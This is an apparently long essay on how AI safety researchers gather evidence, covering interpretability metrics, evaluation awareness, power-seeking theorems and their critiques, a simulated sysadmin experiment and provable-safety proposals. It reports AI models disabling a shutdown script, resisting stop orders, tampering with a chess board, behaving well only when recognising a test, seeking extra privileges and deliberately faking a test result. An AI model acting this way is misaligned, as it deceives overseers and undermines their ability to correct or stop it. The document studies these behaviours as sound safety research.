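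Researchers also try the simplest methods first. In one experiment, an AI model was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut it down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it was instructed not to. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They tested this by stating that shutdown took priority over the maths, and the model then complied every time. They did not need an SAE or any other method that looks inside the network.

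The main risk of proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, which the philosophy paper *Against Proxy* summarises as the rule that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. The pragmatic team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches an AI system writing "I should lie now". Such a detector could get full marks on a benchmark but miss every important lie.

Smith and colleagues had described an SAE that would exploit the average interpretability score in a similar way. Nearly all of its latents each respond to one particular pair of words, while a small group of unreadable latents does nearly all the reconstruction. If the unreadable latents make up 3% of the total and score 0.5, and the rest score a perfect 1, the average is still 0.985. Giving more weight to latents that are active more often would expose this trick, but someone would have to think of the trick first.

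*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, mostly agrees with the pragmatic approach but objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. The team does recommend regularly looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal and testing on different data. These checks are sensible, but they depend on the researchers anticipating their own mistakes.

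Other critics think the approach aims at the wrong thing. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and a metric will end up pursuing only the metric. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends trying to understand networks completely, partly because knowing the mechanism helps when several explanations fit the same behaviour. For instance, a team could reduce lying in an AI system without knowing why it lied, and then be unable to predict when it would start lying again.

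The pragmatic team replies that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, some researchers trained a hidden goal into an AI model, and others who had not been told the goal tried to discover it. A method that finds the goal has passed a demanding test, because the researchers who planted it know the answer and can easily recognise a wrong guess, just as LaLonde knew the true effect of the job training. Whether the same methods would find a goal that arose by accident in a more capable system is a separate question about distribution shift.

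### Using the same test too often

Even a strict test becomes less informative if people keep using it. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of 60. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has about a 2.8% chance of passing. If a good method passes 95% of the time, a pass on the first attempt raises the probability that a method is good from 10% to about 79%.

Now suppose that a team makes small changes to its method, takes the same test after each one and reports only the best score:

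| Attempts | Chance that coin-tossing passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 100 | 94% |

With 100 attempts, a good method is practically certain to pass, and a worthless one is nearly certain to. A reported pass then raises the probability that the method is good from 10% to only 10.5%, the same as the inspector's lenient test, even though the questions have not changed. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell how many attempts came before it. The best of 1,000 coin-tossers would typically score about 66, but only about 50 on new questions.

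This can happen without anyone cheating. Researchers publish what scored well, others build on it, and after a few years many of the choices behind a typical method reflect scores on the same few tests. To avoid a version of this problem, Kantamneni and colleagues had their imaginary practitioner choose methods using only the validation data. Google had released many SAEs for the model they studied, and anyone who tried all of them on the test data and kept the best would probably have seen an improvement even if SAEs were no help.

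The researchers used average test scores to decide which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to include in the study. This could only have made SAEs look better, so it can't explain why they did badly.

The usual remedies are to keep some questions secret, limit the number of attempts and write new tests. Each has drawbacks, especially where a test is expensive to make. The problem is smaller in weather forecasting because forecasts can be checked against new weather every day.

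### AI systems that recognise a test

Unlike a storm, an AI system may behave differently because it is being observed. If it can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test is poor evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, even when the questions are new, because the test itself creates a distribution shift.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that they had trained AI models not to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly sabotaging a task. Covert actions became much rarer in their tests, but the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that greater awareness of being tested made covert actions rarer, and less awareness made them more common. At least part of the improvement could therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

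Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It had become much better at noticing that it was in a test, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model was running. The rate rose to about 8%. (SAEs, which researchers had hoped would find better directions, did no better than this simpler method.)

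The 8% is more believable than the 0%, but it isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate on those tests could be higher. It could also be lower, since interfering with a network's activations can itself cause bad behaviour. To separate the two effects, researchers need to subtract an unrelated direction of the same size and compare the results, much as they needed random networks to interpret the scores of SAEs.

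A badly behaved system can make test results nearly useless even if it doesn't recognise every test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it will pass at least 90% of the time. A well-behaved system might pass 95% of the time, so a pass does little to show which kind of system is being tested.

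## What theorems about AI say about real AI systems

A proof may seem safer than a test if an AI system can behave well whenever it recognises a test. A proof covers every case that meets its premises, including systems nobody has built yet, and its conclusion doesn't depend on how a system behaves while people are watching.

But a theorem is certain only about things that meet its premises. On a flat surface, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. On the Earth, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. This doesn't refute Euclid, because the Earth's surface isn't flat, a fact that has to be found by measurement and can't be learned from his proof. Whether a real AI system meets a theorem's premises is also an empirical question.

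The best-known theorems about dangerous AI concern power-seeking. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued informally that a very intelligent machine would try to survive and gather resources almost regardless of its goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) formalized part of it.

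### A robot at a fork

Their theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite list of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function R gives every state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the largest possible total

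R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the agent passes through. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted, and one with γ close to 0 hardly looks beyond the next state.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left door leads to a single state where the robot is permanently off. The right door leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can stay forever in whichever room it enters. Nobody knows the robot's reward function, so we draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution.

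If the robot is far-sighted enough, nearly all of its total comes from the state it ends up in, so it heads for the best of the four end states. Each is equally likely to be the best, and three are on the right, so the robot goes right with probability 3/4. With a thousand rooms, the probability would be 99.9%. A very short-sighted robot compares only the off state with the corridor and goes right half the time.

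Nobody has given this robot a wish to survive. It usually stays on because there are more places to end up on than off.

The theorems don't require rewards to be independent, because they rely on swapping rewards between end states. Suppose the off state has a reward of 10 and the rooms have 5, 3 and 0, so the robot goes left. If we swap the 10 with the reward of any one room, the robot goes right, so one reward function that favours the off state yields three that don't. The robot goes left in 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four end states, and right in the other 18.

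### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner and colleagues measure how much an agent can achieve from a state s by a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total reward the agent can earn from s, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The corridor has 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

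According to one theorem, if an agent can do everything from one state that it can do from another, once the states are suitably relabelled, then the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward. "Most" here means that, for any distribution, among all the ways of rearranging which states get which rewards, at least as many favour the first state as favour the second.

Another result concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, in the same sense, their optimal policies don't end up stuck in a given state. Modellers often represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave, so in those models these agents tend to avoid shutdown. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. If we replace only the game's scoring rule with an arbitrary one, the optimal policy will usually still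 avoid immediate death.

Turner and his co-authors acknowledged that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite models, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. In an appendix, they describe an environment where, for most reward functions, optimal policies do not seek POWER. They also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they had no formal account of when this would happen.

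They also noted that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If designers who want the robot to turn itself off give the off state the highest reward 99 times in 100, and the reward function is drawn at random the other time, the robot goes right with a probability of 0.75%, compared with 75% in the original calculation. The theorem holds in both cases because it is based on the number of reward functions, regardless of how often each one occurs. May's stability criterion had the same weakness, since it was correct for random ecosystems but real ecosystems aren't random.

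### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the premise of optimality. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on some settings, which might be a utility function, the rewards in a training process or the position of a dial. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if rearranging the settings can turn any choice of A into a choice of B. They prove that if n different rearrangements always do this, and no two of them ever lead to the same settings, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

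In one example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he goes left. Swapping death's utility with either fruit's makes him go right, so at least twice as many utility functions lead to survival as to death.

The result also covers much cruder procedures. A dial with six positions, only one of which kills Pac-Man, is retargetable, and so is a Pac-Man that picks one of the three outcomes at random. A Pac-Man that goes left whatever its settings is not retargetable.

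This generality weakens the conclusion. The random Pac-Man survives two times out of three, so he "tends to seek power" in the sense of the paper's title, but nobody would expect him to resist a programmer who was about to turn him off. Dangerous power-seeking also requires the ability to find ways around obstacles, which retargetability doesn't provide.

Researchers can at least check retargetability by training a system many times with the rewards rearranged and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, which is plausible because a method that can teach only one behaviour isn't very useful.

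They also caution in their paper that, although the agent in the original theorems aims to maximise its reward, a trained network won't necessarily try to get more reward in new situations. In practice, reward is a signal that changes the network's parameters during training. Turner later went further and described the focus on optimal policies as misleading for thinking about aligning AI systems with what people want. He thinks the paper on retargetability is more likely to apply to realistic systems.

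### From most goals to most machines

Several philosophers have asked whether these results support the fear that AI will take power from humanity. Part of their answer is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take time and might fail. An AI system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

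Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the argument for catastrophe requires agents to seek power to an extreme degree. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying all its rivals, partly because it may place some value on the welfare of their people.

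Thorstad then raises three objections to the theorems themselves, down from five in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The first is that the theorems are about the wrong step. Avoiding shutdown would help an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but a system that avoids shutdown isn't necessarily trying to disempower humanity. POWER is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek it to save the whales.

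Thorstad's second objection is that the same counting argument can predict that a robot will choose confinement. Suppose the robot's designers replace the single off state with a sealed dormitory of 30 beds, and the robot can do nothing once it is in one. There are now 30 end states on the left and three on the right. If the rewards are independent, the robot goes left with probability 30/33, or 91%. Thorstad's own version, called Dreamland, is a large network of such states.

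A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then the danger is easy to remedy. Or the defender could say that a sensible robot would see that all the beds are much the same and value them alike. That is surely right, but then we learn little from counting states until we know which differences between them the agent cares about. The LessWrong commenter's million look-alikes had a similar problem, because the count depends on which differences between models matter.

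The objection weakens the theorem more than it weakens the informal argument behind it. An agent that stays on can affect the world in many more ways than one that is off, and many goals depend on at least some of those differences. But that is a claim about goals and the world that the theorem doesn't establish.

Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. He imagines someone who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18 make a crime the most valued outcome. It does not follow that three-quarters of people in this position will commit a crime, or that the rest avoid it only because they were lucky in their upbringing.

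This objection seems to me the strongest of the three, because it identifies the missing premise. To get from the theorem to a prediction, someone has to show that training produces the various rearrangements about equally often, or at least produces the dangerous ones fairly often. The objection doesn't show that training produces safe goals, though. Thorstad is optimistic partly because he thinks language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a question about ethics is weak evidence of what a system will do while working on a difficult task.

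Gallow grants the premise that Thorstad disputes. He assumes that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and works out which choices would be rational for it. He finds that the agent will tend to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose actions that allow it more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. At the robot's fork, staying on keeps more choices open, but in other decisions the option that keeps more choices open may not be the one that helps the agent survive.

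Even the second of these biases is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow concludes that understanding the dangers of AI takes "less speculation and more careful empirical work".

### What survives the criticism

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined how much of the claim can be proved from weaker assumptions about goals and situations. He represents an agent's position as the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from that position. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is again drawn at random. The draw doesn't favour particular outcomes or rule out any range of utility functions, and it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

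If one position lets the agent bring about everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose the first, whatever the details of the draw. If the first position extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept some risk to get it. Survival usually meets the weaker condition, because an agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which has roughly the same result as being destroyed. Information that the agent can get without giving anything up also meets it, since the agent can always ignore the information.

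These results are simple but useful, because they don't require counting states. However, real choices rarely meet their conditions, since nearly every option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney also tried looser definitions of power, one of which still gives a definite tendency. But he proved that no definition can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

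An example with four outcomes shows why. In position A the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Kind of agent | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

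An agent that is easy to please prefers position A, because from there it can avoid the only bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers position B. If we don't know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent will probably choose, so there is no general answer to which position is more powerful.

The prediction becomes stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every kind of agent in Tarsney's framework would want that power, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up too much in the attempt. If future AI systems instead operate among many competing powers, as people do now, he thinks we may learn little about them from the theorems.

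Tarsney also replies to the complaint that the tendencies are weak. He writes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but the theorems give probabilities for agents with random goals, and Tarsney says he has no argument that real AI systems will have such goals. He also doubts the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to maximise expected utility.

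### Tests on trained models

Experiments on AI models can at least show whether the predicted behaviour occurs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes the usual measures, such as whether a model evades human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one experiment, models played chess against a very strong program and occasionally tampered with the board, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play.

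The critique also covers models that disabled a shutdown command, like the one Google DeepMind's team investigated. Disabling the command resembles what the theorem predicts, but that model complied once its instructions were clear. An agent that valued staying on as a means to its goal should have been harder to persuade. Cheating at chess also has a simple explanation, since the instruction was to win.

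In a larger test, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026, *SysAdmin*) had seven models administer a simulated Linux computer. Each run was a single conversation with ten tasks, such as setting up a service or finding a fault. The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete without gaining extra access or control, but where gaining it might seem useful.

The instructions came in four versions. One included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests on its work. Another included a warning that people would review its work for shortcuts. A third included both, and the last included neither. With ten runs of each version for each model, the experiment covered 2,800 tasks. An AI judge read the commands and the models' written reasoning, and flagged actions that went beyond the task to gain or protect power.

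The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers agreed in 40 of those cases. The researchers also sent the models a security alert with a valid code, ordering them to abandon their work. They scored resistance to this order separately and did not count it as power-seeking:

| Model | Power-seeking, after correction | Resistance to the order (average score, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
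| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

The two columns give very different impressions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has by far the highest rate of power-seeking, equivalent to about 22 of its 400 tasks, but it hardly ever resisted the order. Azarm and colleagues think that some of its power-seeking score reflects confusion. It could see the names of later tasks in a queue, and often started on them without being asked, guessing what they required.

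Claude Opus 4.6 had a low rate of power-seeking but rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts ordering it to stop. Refusing such an order was the behavior in the experiment closest to avoiding shutdown, the subject of the theorem. But the model's stated reason was that the alert looked like a trick by an outsider who had stolen the code. The alert had arrived as an ordinary user's message because the researchers had no way to send that model a system message mid-conversation. A human administrator might have been suspicious too. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for better proof that the order was genuine.

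The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with the threat alone and 14 of 700 with neither statement, but these numbers are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking. The threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which went back more often to repair tasks it had failed and wrote that it was trying to stay above 70%.

The researchers tested whether the judge could recognise power-seeking by explicitly telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek extra privileges and to persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which is a useful check, but the cases were blatant and it could still miss subtle ones. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers had adjusted its instructions because it was flagging too much. People who reviewed a sample of the harmless cases agreed with the judge on every one, and the researchers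 assumed that they would have agreed on all 2,749.

The experiment is also some evidence against relying on a model's moral understanding. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 could presumably explain why cheating is wrong as well as GPT-4o could, but they scored highest for gaming the tests on their work. On one task GPT-5 mini faked a result that would satisfy the test, and its written reasoning shows that it did so deliberately.

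These results are evidence about the theorem's conclusion, but they hardly test whether its premises apply to real systems. To test that, researchers would have to train many systems in the same environment with the rewards rearranged, and count how many avoid shutdown. The seven models are commercial products whose developers had tried to make them helpful and obedient, so their goals, if they have any, were not chosen at random. If that training worked, we should expect a low rate of power-seeking.

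A low rate would also be unsurprising if the tasks were too short for power to be useful. Each task allowed at most 25 steps, and even full control over a simulated computer falls far short of the absolute power that makes Tarsney's prediction strong. The researchers tried to make the setting realistic and looked for signs that the models knew it was a test, but they could detect this only when a model wrote it down. The 40 confirmed cases show that such behaviour occurs occasionally in ordinary work, but not how much more common it would be in a more capable system with more to gain.

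### Proofs that a system is safe

The power-seeking theorems are warnings about AI systems in general. Other researchers hope to prove that a particular system is safe. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on it through its Safeguarded AI programme.

The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may allow for a small probability of failure.

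Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid, and the specification is that no hospital loses power for more than a minute. The world model contains equations for the flow of current and probabilities for storms, breakdowns and demand. The verifier proves that, in this model, the chance of a violation within a year is at most one in a million.

The engineers want to know the chance in the real world. If the model's probability for any event could differ from the true one by up to d, then

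P(violation in the world) ≤ P(violation in the model) + d

With d at 1%, the bound is 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or just over 1%. Almost all of it comes from the possible error in the model, so even a proof that a violation was impossible in the model would only lower the bound to 1%. The true risk could be much smaller, but the proof can't establish that.

The error can come from something ordinary. Squirrels cause many power cuts, and a model could omit them even if it were perfect in every other respect. Errors also build up over time. If the probabilities for each step may be wrong by 0.01%, those for a sequence of 100 steps may be wrong by about 1%.

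To rule out a failure rate higher than one in a million with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million independent trials without a failure, by the formula for the bus inspector's checks. If they could run that many trials under realistic conditions, they would have little need for the proof.

A good reply to this objection is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. Instead of estimating tomorrow's demand, engineers can give a range that is sure to contain it. The verifier then has to prove that the system is safe for every value in the range, and the proof holds as long as the true value is inside it. If a measurement falls outside the range, a simple backup system can take over. Engineers can also test the parts of the model separately and use the proof to cover combinations of conditions that nobody has tried.

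This should work best for systems that engineers already understand well, such as power grids, where a proof could be very valuable. But a wider range makes the proof harder, and if the range is wide enough, no useful system will pass. A range also covers only the quantities in the model, so it doesn't protect against what Thompson and Smith call a Big Surprise, an important event that the model can't produce.

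The difficulty is greater for general-purpose AI. To prove that a chatbot will never talk anyone into something harmful, the verifier would need a world model of how people react to what they read, and a specification that defines harm. Nobody has either in a form precise enough for a proof. It may be possible to prove a narrower claim, such as that the chatbot's software can't send data to any other computer, but this leaves out most of what people worry about.

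### Models rich enough to contain the danger

Vojtěch Kovařík, an AI safety researcher, has raised the more basic worry that we can learn about a danger from a mathematical model only if the danger can arise in the model. The robot at the fork can avoid being turned off, but there are no people in the model, so the robot can't take power from anyone.

Many standard test environments for AI have the same limitation. In Cart Pole, a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, and no state of the model represents anyone being hurt. Other environments allow only the outcomes their designers considered relevant. For example, a door may be open or closed, but the program can't destroy it. This is sensible for most purposes, but such a model can't show an AI system finding a strategy that its designers hadn't thought of.

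Some models are richer. Millions of people can die in the strategy game Civilization V, for example, but its makers never meant it to model the risks from AI accurately. Kovařík knew of no model that was both rich enough for the danger to arise and reasonably accurate. The rich models can show that AI would be dangerous if the world worked as they do, but they can't show whether the world works that way.

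He ran into this difficulty when he tried to analyse a proposal for making AI safer. The proposal worked in models simple enough for him to analyse, but so did the standard method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, which was easier to use. The models were too simple to contain the problem that the proposal was meant to solve. When he made them rich enough to contain it, he could no longer analyse them rigorously. He did find a few simple models in which the two methods gave different results, but only by giving up any claim that the models resembled reality.

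Kovařík suspects that every problem requires models of some minimum complexity, and that we can't learn anything interesting about the world from simpler ones. For the risks from AI, that minimum may be too high for formal analysis, at least for now. He isn't fully convinced of this, and thinks researchers may be able to divide the question into parts simple enough to study separately.

One researcher's experience is weak evidence for such a general limit. Physics also offers a hopeful precedent, since density and viscosity are enough to predict how an ordinary liquid flows. But physicists could test real liquids to check that no other properties mattered, and nobody has a superintelligent AI system to compare with a model.

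## Whether AI safety theory can do without experiments

Nobody has a superintelligent AI to compare with a model, so theorists have to decide how much they can learn from existing systems. Altair, whose post drew the comment about a million look-alikes, thinks he can learn almost nothing from them for his own work. He spends his time reading mathematics, "pacing around thinking really hard" and trying to prove theorems, and he has never felt that he needed an experiment next.

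Researchers in his field, agent foundations, are still looking for the right mathematical objects to describe agents. He hopes, for example, to find an exact concept of a corrigible agent, roughly one that lets people correct it or switch it off, and then to prove theorems that help engineers build one. He doesn't object to other AI safety researchers running experiments on existing models, because they are asking different questions.

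### The reasons for not experimenting

Powerful agents do not exist yet, and Altair thinks that building one to experiment on would be fatally dangerous. The commenter replied that scientists often look for things nobody has found, such as a room-temperature superconductor. This reply addresses only the first point, not the danger. A laboratory whose new material fails to superconduct loses a few weeks and tries another, but if Altair is right, experimenting on a powerful agent may kill everyone.

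The danger is no reason to avoid experiments on weaker systems. Altair avoids them because he thinks existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. The commenter objected that humans are generally intelligent and sometimes act like agents, and that researchers can test current AI models very cheaply. A theory of agents that covers neither humans nor current models would have to start applying at some higher level of ability, and nobody would have evidence that it did. Nate Soares, a prominent writer on the risks from AI, expects the first powerful AI systems to be messy collections of badly connected parts with no clearly separate goal. If he is right, a theory of neatly structured agents may not cover the systems that matter most.

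Human behaviour already provides one useful test of AI safety theory. Coherence theorems show, roughly, that an agent will lose out unless it acts as if it were maximising a single measure of value. Someone who pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa and a third to swap cocoa for tea ends up with the original tea and three pence less. But the theorems assume that an agent's preferences never change and don't depend on what happened before. Someone who usually prefers coffee may sensibly want tea after drinking two coffees. The theorems are valid, but ordinary observation shows that people don't meet their premises.

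Altair's deeper reason is that he needs more understanding rather than more data. Chemists needed a great deal of data because everyday experience is compatible with many theories of matter. With AI, he argues, researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to work out what follows from them. Those laws determine the answers, just as axioms determine whether a conjecture is true.

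Weather forecasting shows the risk of relying too much on deduction from known laws. Richardson knew the main laws of the atmosphere, but his forecast still failed badly. A conclusion can follow from such laws and still be impossible to work out by hand.

Another commenter under Altair's post thought that agents might resemble complex systems, where theorists can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. They gave Kleiber's law as an example of an observation that guided theory. An animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Researchers first found this pattern in measurements and later derived it from the networks that carry supplies around the body.

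Finally, Altair says that decades of living among agents and intensive discussions with other researchers have given him enough information about them. But he also concedes that Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, even though he knew people who could calculate, because nothing in his life suggested the idea of a computing machine. If the right kind of experience matters that much, people who have met only humans, animals and early AI systems may be in the same position.

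### How much of the dispute is about timing

In his replies, Altair narrowed his claim. He said that by "experiments" he had meant things like running PyTorch, a standard program for training neural networks, at the present stage. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for concrete ways to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised to need a few more.

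This is partly reasonable, because a vague idea is compatible with almost any result, so researchers learn very little from testing it too early. But if they wait, a false assumption can shape years of work before anyone checks it. May published his argument about random ecosystems in 1972, and Jacquet and her colleagues ran their shuffling tests 44 years later, in 2016.

A third commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which tries to explain all particles and forces but makes its most distinctive predictions at energies far higher than any experiment can reach. The commenter thought theorists in both fields use observations mainly as targets to fit their models to. Altair answered that he wants a theory of agency in general, not of idealised superintelligence, and that he wants it to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

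The critic asked to see some of those predictions. Altair's answer is good in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with his original argument. If the theory will eventually make predictions about current AI models, then those models must show at least part of the phenomenon, and experiments on them could rule out some candidate theories before anyone completes one.

### Ideas that came from thought first

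The original commenter had written that approaches which ignore evidence "almost universally fail". Another reader replied with a list of ideas that came from thinking rather than from the laboratory:

- Albert Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity
- Galileo's concepts of instantaneous velocity and relative motion
- Leo Szilard's solution to the puzzle of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to break the laws of heat
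- Rolf Landauer's limit on the energy that computing requires
- Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be a crystal without a repeating pattern
- formal logic, information theory and Turing machines

The commenter answered that many of these were philosophy rather than mathematics, and that they succeeded only because scientists later compared them with experiments, repaired the flawed ones and threw others away. This fits Schrödinger's prediction well, since scientists needed X-ray pictures and chemistry to establish the structure of DNA, but it fits formal logic badly, because nobody ran an experiment to find out whether Aristotle's syllogisms were valid. Experience can show whether a branch of logic or mathematics is useful, which is a different question from whether it is correct. The commenter went too far in saying that the approach had failed universally.

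The reader who made the list also pointed out that most experiments are forgotten, and that a low success rate can be worth accepting if the successes are valuable enough. That is true if someone can recognise the successes. Suppose researchers develop 100 theories of agents and one of them is right. If they can test the theories, they get the full benefit of the right one. If they can't, and have no other way to choose, they have a 1% chance of building on the right theory. The value of the rare success is therefore a reason to fund tests as well as theory.

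The two sides also disagreed about which past sciences the study of agents resembles. The commenter had quoted an older argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that physics is a misleading guide. Ngo argued that people who insisted the planets follow a simple rule were eventually proved right, but people who insist on a simple rule for successful companies may spend years on elegant equations and learn less than someone who simply tries things. In the same discussion, Ngo replied that he had changed his mind and now thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Counting famous successes can't test either view, because people choose the examples after they know how each science turned out.

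### What Turing started from

Altair's favourite comparison is with the theory of computation. He writes that Alan Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers, had a lot of experience with computers, and surely didn't need experiments for his 1936 paper.

The last point is right, but the first is doubtful. One commenter, recalling Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing, wrote that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics set by David Hilbert. Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic is provable. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing first had to define what a mechanical procedure is.

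In 1936 nobody had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations. Turing's definition is an idealised description of such a person, who reads one symbol at a time, writes another, moves along the paper and remembers which step comes next. Turing therefore had a real target system, which he knew well from doing calculations himself. This supports Altair's view that familiarity can replace experiments.

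But calculation by rule is unusually easy to describe. People had designed the rules so that a clerk could follow them without judgement, so a model of the clerk could leave out most of what makes people complicated. Turing could also check his definition against a very different one that Alonzo Church had just proposed, and he proved that both cover exactly the same calculations. When separate attempts to define an idea turn out to be equivalent, that is good reason to think they have captured something real.

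Agent foundations does not yet have that kind of agreement. Altair himself says that researchers are "not totally sure" which abstract thing they are studying. The commenter thought computation might be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and saw no reason to assume agency is another. Consciousness, for instance, has no such definition so far. Agency may still turn out to have one, but Turing's success is weak evidence until someone finds it.

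### What nuclear physicists measured first

Altair also says that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and explosions "(mostly) right on the first try". He hopes a similar number of theorists could do the same for AI.

The physicists relied heavily on measurements. Chemists discovered nuclear fission by experiment in 1938. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, it built a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite to measure how neutrons multiplied in them. As the final pile grew, the team kept counting neutrons so it could estimate in advance when a chain reaction would sustain itself.

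A measurement also kept the Los Alamos laboratory from building a bomb that would not have worked. The laboratory had planned to set off plutonium by firing one piece into another, as in a gun. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously far more often than those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. The pieces would have begun to react too early and blown themselves apart. The laboratory switched to a different design and tested it in July 1945.

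The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima supports Altair better, since nobody had tested a complete one. But its designers had measured the properties of the uranium and knew how much they needed. The bomb worked the first time because they had already tested its parts many times.

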